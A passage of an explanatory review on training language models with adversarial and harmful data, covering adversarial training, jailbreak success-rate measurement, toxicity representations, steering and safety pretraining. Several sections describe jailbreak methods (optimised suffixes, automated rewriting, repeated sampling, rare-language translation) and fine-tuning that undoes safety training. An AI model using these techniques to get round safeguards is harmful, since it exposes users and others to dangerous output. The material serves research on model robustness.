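# Training language models on adversarial and harmful examples: effects on robustness and on internal representations of harm

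## What does it mean to train a language model on adversarial or harmful examples?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To make a model hard to misuse, developers usually keep harmful material out of its training data or teach it to refuse requests for it. Some researchers instead train the model on attacks, on disturbances of its own internal states, or on harmful text itself. Several of these experiments have produced models that resist misuse better and seem to have a clearer internal concept of harm, but others have produced models that refuse too much or are simply worse.

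Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from large amounts of data (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). It assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then adapts this base model to its intended use with smaller, selected data sets and feedback on its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training.

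Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or they have raters compare answers and train the model toward the ones the raters prefer. This works fairly well in ordinary use, but Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse an elaborate attack string and then comply when the same request is written in the past tense or in a rarely used language.

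### Three kinds of exposure

An adversarial example is an input, or a change to a model's internal state, that someone has chosen to make the model behave badly. A harmful example is toxic or dangerous text, or a harmful request with its answer, whether or not anyone built it as an attack. Training on one teaches the model to output very different things from training on the other, though people loosely call both "training on bad data."

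The most direct kind of exposure is training the model to respond safely to attack prompts. Each prompt contains a harmful request and whatever disguise got it past the safeguards, and the target output is a refusal or some other harmless reply. The training data often includes harmful answers too, but the training update makes them less probable.

Perturbation training changes the numbers inside a model instead of using written attacks. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through layers that compute further numbers, called activations. Researchers can alter embeddings or activations directly to make a harmful answer as likely as possible, and train the model to refuse anyway. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturbed embeddings and trained the model to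 answer every harmful request with "Sorry, I can't do that." In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) deleted the signal in the activations that normally triggers a refusal while training the model to refuse without it.

When the pretraining corpus contains harmful text, the model instead learns to predict the harmful text itself. For example, a model trained on threads from an abusive forum learns to write abusive posts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed posts from the forum 4chan into a clean web corpus and found that their base models grew more toxic as the share of such posts rose. They hoped that a model trained on plenty of toxic text would represent toxicity distinctly enough for developers to suppress it cleanly in post-training. Fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant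 answers also teaches the model to produce harmful text, and because it comes after safety training, it can undo that training.

So the fact that a model learned to refuse attacks is not evidence that toxic pretraining text helps. Even if such text did help, that would not show that training a model to give harmful answers is safe.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Training on adversarial examples comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raised the classifier's error. On handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained such a network on a mixture of clean and freshly altered images, all with correct labels, its error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. Networks trained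 with random noise instead still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial images, depending on the type of noise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then expressed the procedure as a single optimisation problem and replaced the one-step shift with a search of many small steps. Their best digit classifier stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran, and their classifier for small colour photographs reached 46%.

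In the notation now common for language models, the problem is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input from the data set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the output the model ought to give, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. A change to the input is written $\delta$, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes an attacker may make, for example all those below a certain size. The loss $L$ is large when the model's output is far from $y$. The inner problem, the $\max$, is to find the allowed change that raises the loss the most while the weights are held fixed. The outer problem is to adjust $\theta$ to reduce the average of that worst-case loss over the data set (the $\mathbb{E}$). In practice, training alternates between finding these changes and updating the weights.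 The search has to be repeated because the worst change for the old weights may have no effect on the model with the new ones.

Mądry and colleagues valued this form because it guarantees that if the loss is small under the worst allowed change, it is small under every allowed change. The guarantee covers only the changes in $\Delta$, and it holds only if the search found something close to the worst one. Hu and colleagues add that it depends on $\mathcal{D}$. They say existing methods search hard near a small, fixed set of prompts, and ordinary rephrasings far from that set remain dangerous.

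Adversarial training has a different goal for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier should keep its label when the pixels change slightly, whereas Hu and colleagues describe the requirement for a chatbot as output safety, whatever the prompt. The attacker's aim is also narrower. In their version, Xhonneux and colleagues use an inner search for the perturbation that makes one particular harmful answer most probable, then an outer update that raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer. They also train on ordinary conversations, because a model could otherwise do very well on the objective by refusing everything.

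The other difference is that text is discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one per cent, but no word is one per cent of the way from "cake" to "bomb". An attacker who appends a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ suffixes to choose from. In an image attack, the gradient shows exactly which way to change the pixels, but in text it is only a rough guide to which token to swap in. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the standard suffix search takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack, and adversarial training needs new attacks throughout. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that attacks that reword whole prompts also require a lot of computation.

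Searching over tokens is slow, which explains much of the field's direction. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a shift from searching over tokens to perturbing embeddings, and then to perturbing hidden layers. Embeddings and activations vary continuously, so the older search methods used on images work quickly on them. But a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no text that anyone could type, so only experiments can show whether training against these attacks protects a model from real ones.

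### Counting successful attacks

Most of those experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The table lists the common attack types and the rates that Hu and colleagues measured on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, before any adversarial training. They used 100 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful if an automated judge scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

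| Attack type | What the attacker does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | Searches for a string of tokens that, added to the request, makes a harmful answer likely | 39% |
| Automated rewriting | Has a second language model rephrase the request until one version works | 30% |
| Repeated sampling, request unchanged | Sends the same request many times and keeps the worst answer | 33% |
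| Repeated sampling, request varied | Sends many copies, each with random small alterations | 99% |

The crudest attack in the table does best by a wide margin, which suggests that the number of tries matters a great deal. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of $p = 1\%$, where the chance reaches about 60% after 90 tries even though no single try is more effective than the first. They also sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. None of their three judges counted any successes with one try per request, but with 100 tries per request, the judge they considered most specific counted success on half of the requests.

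The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest of the three looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. The most specific is a language model that follows a written scoring guide and rates how detailed and convincing the reply is. One attack translates the request into rarely used languages. Its average success rate across three small models was 96.0% with the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% with the scoring-guide judge. Nguyen and colleagues then read 50 of the replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

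The study by Nguyen and colleagues is small, and nobody independently checked the scoring-guide judge in this setting. On the repeated requests, an informal reading by hand found a success rate of about 42%, compared with 50% according to the judge. The researchers suspect that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible, though they concede that some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge miscounted.

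Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such choices distort published comparisons. One well-known paper reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model, but it used the highest-scoring of 392 replies to each request for its own attack and a single reply for the rival. Judges can also err in different directions on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both truly fail on half of the requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. The same problem can arise when comparing a model before and after adversarial training. If training changes how the model words its replies, part of an apparent gain may come from a change in the judge's errors.

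### Features, directions and overlap

Researchers describe a model's internal concepts, including harm, in terms of its activations, the long list of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often find that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a point lies along that feature direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

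Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition and demonstrate it in very small networks. They gave one network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent about 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes the others look slightly active. This interference does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together.

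A sheet of paper is enough to show what overlap does. Draw three arrows of length one from the same point, for toxicity, anger and slang, and spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a feature $i$ by its worst overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

Here $v_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$, and the dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it shares a line with at least one of them. Arrows that point in opposite directions also share a line, which is why the formula uses the absolute value. In the even layout, every feature scores 0.5. If toxicity instead points straight up, and anger and slang both point to the right, one 10 degrees above the horizontal and the other 10 degrees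 below, the entanglement of toxicity drops to 0.17, while that of anger and slang rises to 0.94. This makes toxicity easier to isolate but the other two harder.

Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. They run texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless through the model, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups with a flat boundary (in two dimensions, a straight line). The classifier's accuracy on texts not used for fitting shows how well the concept can be read from the activations.

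Activation steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. While the model generates text, researchers add or subtract a multiple of a feature direction to strengthen or weaken the concept. The more that direction overlaps with others, the more steering affects those other concepts too. Subtracting a full unit of toxicity moves the reading along the anger arrow by half a unit in the even layout, but by only 0.17 in the uneven one. Li and colleagues care about entanglement because forceful steering could damage the model's general abilities where toxicity shares its direction with common, unrelated concepts.

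### What "disentangled" means

Papers that report a more disentangled concept of harm use the term in different ways. Some base the claim on a linear probe becoming more accurate, and others on low overlap with other features, as in the formula above. A probe can be accurate even when overlap is high. For example, it might separate toxic from harmless texts almost perfectly along a direction close to the one for anger. Using that direction to steer the model away from toxicity would then also mute the anger of characters in a story. Li and colleagues measure overlap in a toy network whose features they built and can list, and probe accuracy in a real language model, where even the number of features is hard to estimate.

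Training on harmful examples may change whether a model recognises harm, whether it refuses, or both. A model might have one direction in its activations that tracks whether it takes a request to be harmful, and another that causes it to decline. Yu and colleagues use a single direction for both. They average the activations over 500 harmful prompts, subtract the average over 500 harmless ones, and use the difference both to predict harmfulness and to control refusal. This method can hardly distinguish the two in a safety-trained model, because the harmful prompts are mostly the ones that the model refuses. Separating them requires cases where they differ, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it declines. A model that fails to recognise a disguised request as harmful has a different fault from one that recognises the harm and complies, and training that fixes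 one fault may not fix the other.

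## Does toxic text in pretraining give a model a clearer concept of toxicity?

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data so that models will write less of it, but this may also make models worse at recognising it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects in models with 1.5 billion weights. They took C4, a large corpus of web pages, removed every document that an automatic scorer rated above a chosen toxicity threshold, and pretrained a model on the rest. Then they fine-tuned each model to classify hate speech and offensive remarks. The models trained on heavily filtered data generated the least toxicity but were also the worst at identifying it. The best classifier on every test set was a model pretrained on C4 with only the least toxic documents removed.

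The effects on recognition were modest. In a related experiment on a more varied corpus, Longpre and colleagues left out the general web crawl, which made up more than a quarter of the data and contained much of the toxic text. The score on the most affected recognition test fell from 88.7 to 85.3, and on another from 90.8 to 90.0. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not erase the loss, though some of it may come from having less data. The researchers advised developers to favour recognition during pretraining and suppress toxic output in later stages.

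A model can have some internal signal for toxicity without being trained on large amounts of toxic text. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) studied BERT, an older language model trained on Wikipedia and books. They masked the offensive words in toxic sentences, recorded how the model's representation of each sentence changed, and looked for the few directions that accounted for most of the changes. When they removed these directions, almost no toxic representations remained. The open questions are how cleanly a model represents toxicity and whether more toxic text in pretraining would make that representation cleaner.

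Li and colleagues thought that toxic text in pretraining would give a model a clearer concept of toxicity. They reasoned that filtering makes toxicity rare in the training data, and that a rare concept may have to share its direction in the model's representations with more common ones. Earlier work had also suggested that post-training only bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text, without removing it, so they proposed strengthening the model's knowledge of toxicity instead.

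### Twelve features in four dimensions

Li and colleagues first tried the idea on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that was small enough to examine closely. Its training data came from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols according to its own rule. Each generator could produce four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. The network's internal state for each token had four numbers, so the 12 features had to share four dimensions.

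Some overlap is then unavoidable, and a result from signal theory called the Welch bound shows how much. Take $N$ arrows of length one in $M$ dimensions, and square the dot product of every arrow with every arrow, itself included. These squares add up to at least $N^2/M$, which here is $144/4 = 36$. The arrows' products with themselves account for 12 of that. At least 24 remains for the 132 ordered pairs of different arrows, or 0.182 per pair. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of this average:

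$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11\times 4}} \;\approx\; 0.43$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the entanglement of feature $i$, its largest overlap with any other feature. Li and colleagues treat 0.43 as the lowest possible average entanglement, although the formula sets a minimum only for the most entangled feature. No arrangement of 12 features reaches this bound exactly, because at most six lines in four dimensions can all make the same angle with one another.

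Li and colleagues then made one generator rarer than the other two and varied how much data it contributed, training ten networks on each mixture. When the generator was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As it contributed more data, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average of the other features, about 0.8. That average is far above the theoretical minimum. Twelve random directions in four dimensions would average about 0.84, so the networks separated even their common features only slightly better than chance.

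In the toy experiment, scarcity made a feature more entangled than its neighbours, and more data removed the extra entanglement. Li and colleagues do not report that seeing a feature often made it much less entangled than the others, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than the one about toxicity.

Frequency does seem to matter in real language models, at least for facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map to eight examples and used it to edit the model's activations. If the map captures how the model links musicians to instruments, an edit should make the model name the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits correlated with how often the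 two terms of a relation appeared together in the training data ($r = 0.82$). In a model with 7 billion weights, the edits worked almost every time once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. In a model with 1 billion weights, the threshold was about 4,000. These results held regardless of how far pretraining had progressed when the model reached that count.

Merullo and colleagues also found that a model can answer questions well without such a clean representation. The 7-billion-weight model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. In the training data, a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. A model trained on filtered text might likewise recognise toxicity without a clean direction for it, but the analogy is loose, since toxicity is not a link between two names and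 the study is correlational. If a threshold of a few thousand examples did apply to toxicity, even the smallest dose in the next experiment, about a billion tokens of forum posts, would far exceed it, and larger doses should add little.

### Probing a real model

Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from scratch on mixtures of clean text from C4 and posts from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of 5%, so the corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. They included the 25% mixture only to be sure of going past the best proportion, and they do not recommend it.

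Because the clean text stayed constant, the models with more 4chan also saw more text overall. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on general knowledge, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with a 20% share, then dropped to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all of these models are weak. 4chan also differs from C4 in more than toxicity, which is a harder problem. Its posts are informal, argumentative and often political, and no model was trained on the same quantity of harmless forum posts for comparison.

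The base models pretrained on a larger share of 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. Li and colleagues tested this by giving each model four worked examples and asking whether a new statement was toxic.

To find out whether the internal concept had become clearer too, Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to the model's attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 of them, 16 in each of its 24 layers. They used 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity, taken from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of toxic and harmless remarks about 13 demographic groups. They fitted the probes on four fifths of the statements and tested them on the rest. They compared only the two extremes, the model with no 4chan text and the one with 25%.

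The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model. Li and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference and a p-value of 0.0002. These are inconsistent, since an interval that narrow and that far from zero would normally go with a much smaller p-value. A comparison across the heads of two models is also weak evidence of how much the result would vary if the pretraining were repeated. The gain among the best heads may matter more than the average, because steering uses only the best heads and the 25% model had more heads with unusually high accuracy.

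They also looked up the 50 vocabulary entries closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic entries for the clean model and 11 for the one trained with toxic text. Most entries on both lists are fragments of words. Both lists also contain neutral names for groups of people, such as "Gay" on one and "Jews" on the other, so the directions may partly track whom a text is about.

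None of this measures entanglement, although Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity becomes less entangled as the share of toxic data rises. The appendices add benchmark scores, maps of each head's accuracy and the lists of vocabulary entries, but they do not measure how much toxicity overlaps with any other feature. Li and colleagues could have got a partial answer without listing every feature in the model, for instance by fitting directions for anger, profanity and politics and checking how much each overlapped with toxicity.

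### Steering the model away from toxicity

A clearer concept of toxicity is useful mainly if it makes toxicity easier to suppress. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues used a form of activation steering called inference-time intervention. They selected 30 attention heads with accurate probes and shifted their activations away from toxicity while the model generated text. They tried weak, medium and strong shifts.

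Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API, an automatic scorer trained on forum comments, rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also recorded each model's loss on ordinary web text to measure how much the steering damages its general ability. A higher loss means the model predicts the next token less well.

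| Pretraining data | Intervention | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
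| 10% 4chan | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan is clearly more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering raises the loss of both models by 0.03, but it lowers the 4chan model's ToxiGen toxicity score by 33 points, to 16.25, and the clean model's by only 5. Even with strong steering, the clean model scores 19.82, and its loss is 2.88, compared with 2.65 for the weakly steered 4chan model. At those losses, the clean model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely next tokens, and the 4chan model among 14. These results are the paper's best evidence that toxic pretraining text can make a model easier to control.

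On Real Toxicity Prompts the advantage is much smaller. With weak steering, the 4chan model has a toxicity score of 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needs medium steering to reach 20.41, at a loss of 2.72. At lower toxicity levels the two are nearly tied, with 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 for the 4chan model and 13.33 at a loss of 2.88 for the clean one. Li and colleagues fitted their probes on ToxiGen, so part of the large gain on ToxiGen may be specific to that kind of text.

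Medium steering also raises the 4chan model's loss more than the clean model's (0.23 versus 0.12), as does strong steering (0.61 versus 0.28). If toxicity had a more isolated direction in the 4chan model, steering along it should disturb other abilities less. These results don't support that idea, but they don't refute it either, because the same nominal strength may be a larger push in one model than in the other. The increase in loss also casts some doubt on the lowest toxicity score in the table, 2.63. The scorer rates only toxicity, so a badly damaged model may score well by writing text that makes little sense.

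A short instruction to be respectful and unbiased lowered the 4chan model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.08 to 24.84, but barely changed the clean model's score. The 4chan model therefore seems to have learned something about toxicity that it can use to follow an ordinary instruction. This evidence doesn't depend on probes or directions.

Li and colleagues also tried labelling their pretraining text, using methods from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023). The better of the two labelled models scored 18.99 on ToxiGen at a loss of 2.73, close to the weakly steered 4chan model. On Real Toxicity Prompts it scored 30.09, hardly better than the clean model with no intervention.

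### The best dose, and other kinds of post-training

With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, although it stayed below the clean model's level. Toxicity detection kept improving beyond 10%, so the models that recognised toxicity best were not the easiest to steer. This is some evidence against the idea that models become easier to control because they have a clearer concept of toxicity. Probe accuracies for the 10% model could help settle the question, but Li and colleagues did not publish them.

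Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for their main table after seeing how all the mixtures performed on these tests, which makes its results look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. Picking the best of five mixtures is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one on ToxiGen, but it could easily explain some of the smaller differences. The best mixture may also differ for a larger model or a longer pretraining run, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find it by experiment.

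They then tried two common kinds of post-training that do not use a toxicity direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. This reduced the ToxiGen score to 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. The lowest score was 37.45, with 15% 4chan data. With two training runs per mixture, a difference of less than two points is too small to draw conclusions from.

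Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the differences were large:

| Share of 4chan in pretraining | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen after DPO | 38.86 | 33.91 | 27.45 | 26.88 | 29.34 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO | 29.67 | 19.85 | 13.02 | 13.19 | 15.97 |
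| Loss after DPO | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 2.75 |

These numbers are in some ways more persuasive than the steering results because the gain appears on both sets of prompts with almost no increase in loss, and developers already use DPO widely. It is unclear why supervised fine-tuning benefits so much less. DPO also trains the model away from the rejected answers, and a model that represents toxicity well may learn more from the contrast, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

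### Does it make the model harder to attack?

A model can give dangerous instructions in polite language, so low toxicity does not show that it resists misuse. Li and colleagues therefore attacked their models with optimised suffixes on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 80% of the requests for the clean model and 82% for the model with 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. Li and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to attack.

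The sample is too small to support that. The steered rates correspond to 92 and 77 successes out of 200. If we treat the two sets of attacks as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46\times 0.54}{200}+\frac{0.385\times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The observed difference is 7.5 points, about one and a half standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +17 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Comparing the outcomes request by request might give a sharper answer, but Li and colleagues report only the totals.

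Strong steering also leaves the two models with different losses, 3.23 for the 4chan model and 2.88 for the clean model, and a larger sample would not fix this. A model that has become worse at writing in general will also produce usable harmful answers less often. A fairer test would attack the 4chan model under medium steering, where its loss is 2.85, but Li and colleagues do not report one. They also do not say who or what judged whether an attack had succeeded.

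Steering lowered the attack success rate by 34 points in the clean model and by 43.5 points in the model pretrained on toxic text, far more than sampling error can explain. Some of that drop may again come from general damage to the model. Without steering, toxic pretraining gave no protection against the attacks.

### Later experiments

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with raw toxic text on a larger model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test. Its models had 1.7 billion weights, not many more than Olmo-1B, but they trained on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as in the earlier experiment. The harmful material in their data was web text rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals and, in one version, a special marker for unsafe passages. The researchers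 introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

Under ordinary text generation, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four. Linear probes on the final layer also separated safe from unsafe web text better when the treated material had been present for longer. Both results fit the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful content to represent it well. But the probes improved only slightly without the markers. They improved more with the markers, and predicting the markers amounts to direct practice at telling safe text from unsafe.

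As in the Olmo experiments, the models with the clearest separation were not the safest. The probes did best when Sam and colleagues introduced the treated text at the start of pretraining, but the safest base models under ordinary generation were those first trained on it after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The timing made no noticeable difference to the success of optimised-suffix attacks under ordinary generation.

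The findings on toxicity may not extend to dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights with the medical tokens filtered out. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, although the earlier findings on toxicity had led Rathi and Radford to expect that filtering might make refusal harder to teach. One plausible reason is that a model can recognise a medical question without having learned the answer. Toxicity, however, often lies in a remark's wording and intent, so a model may need to train on a lot of toxic text to recognise the less obvious cases.

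## Should harmful text be kept, rewritten, labelled or removed?

The best evidence for keeping harmful text in a pretraining corpus is still the experiment with 4chan posts, in which Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text were easier to steer away from toxicity. Filtering may also be less useful than people assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, if trained for long enough, tolerate low-quality web text and even benefit from it. But that finding concerns text such as badly written product pages, and may not apply to abusive posts or weapons manuals.

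### Rewriting and labelling

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared several treatments of the same web text. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code and mathematics, and processed the harmful pages in stages.

They first had a commercial language model rate a sample of pages for harm from 0 to 5. Two cheaper classifiers then rated the rest, and each page received the higher of its two scores, so a high score from either classifier was enough to flag it.

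A small open model rewrote the pages with scores from 1 to 3. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching, with little text beyond a caption and a comment form. The model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The rewritten corpus came to about 100 billion tokens.

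For pages with scores of 4 or 5, Maini and colleagues generated dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as prose articles that teach the same lesson, and called the articles "moral education".

Labelling leaves the harmful passage in the corpus and marks it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions in unsafe passages until it made up 5% of the sequence. They never put it in safe text. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag wherever the text is turning harmful, and the researchers used that prediction to guide generation. If $y'$ is a partial answer and $\tau$ is the tag, the model's own estimate of the danger is

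$$p_\tau(y') = f_\theta(\tau \mid y')$$

which is the probability that the next token would be the tag. The search keeps several partial answers at once. At each step it extends them all with likely next tokens, computes $p_\tau$ for every extension, and discards the half with the highest values. From the remaining half, it keeps the extensions that the model considers most probable as text.

This search has two weaknesses. It always discards half the candidates, so if all are harmful, it still keeps the less harmful half. It also protects a model only if the operator chooses to run it, and anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without it.

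Maini and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests from four standard collections, without optimised suffixes or other disguises. After post-training that included refusals, all the models did well. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The attack success rate rose to 38.8% for the standard model but stayed at 8.4% for the model with every treatment. The table shows the results as they added the treatments one by one.

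| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| All web text, untreated | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tags added | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model five points worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. They may be right, but the safest pages are also a smaller and narrower selection of text, and the researchers warn that training only on them loses factual coverage. They don't report repeating the pretraining runs, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to chance.

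The drop from 43.8% to 33.6% is more informative because it came from adding rewritten text, most of which contains no refusals. It suggests that a model can benefit from training on text about harmful subjects without training on the harmful originals. The refusal dialogues, by contrast, directly train the behaviour being tested. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by only 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the tags (11.6).

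They also argue that the tags must be present from pretraining onwards. A model given the tags only during fine-tuning had a success rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the full treatment. However, that model started from standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral education. A fairer comparison would add the tags during fine-tuning to the model that scored 20.0%.

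### When the treated text arrives

Sam and colleagues used this treated text in their timing experiment, where the models trained on safe text alone until it was introduced. The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Best start, ordinary generation | Best start, tag-avoiding search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% of pretraining | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
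| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised suffixes | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The search probably works best with an early start because it depends on how accurately the model predicts the tag, and an early start gives the model more practice. The linear probes also did best when the tags were there from the start, which fits this explanation. But in the last row of the table, the model with the cleanest separation was less robust to optimised suffixes than the models that started later, even though all of them used the search. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

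For ordinary generation, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn well from safety material, and that starting too early may teach it shallow rules. But an earlier start also means more treated text, so their design cannot separate timing from quantity. Of the 600 billion training tokens, all 600 billion come from the treated mixture with the earliest start, 480 billion with the next and 240 billion with the latest. They reply that more treated text did not always produce a safer model, so timing must matter too. However, safety could peak at an intermediate amount, as it did when Li and colleagues steered their 4chan models. Giving every model the same amount of treated text at different times would isolate the effect of timing.

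The experiment also gives some idea of how much removal lowers performance. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included treated text from the start. Their averages across seven general benchmarks were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

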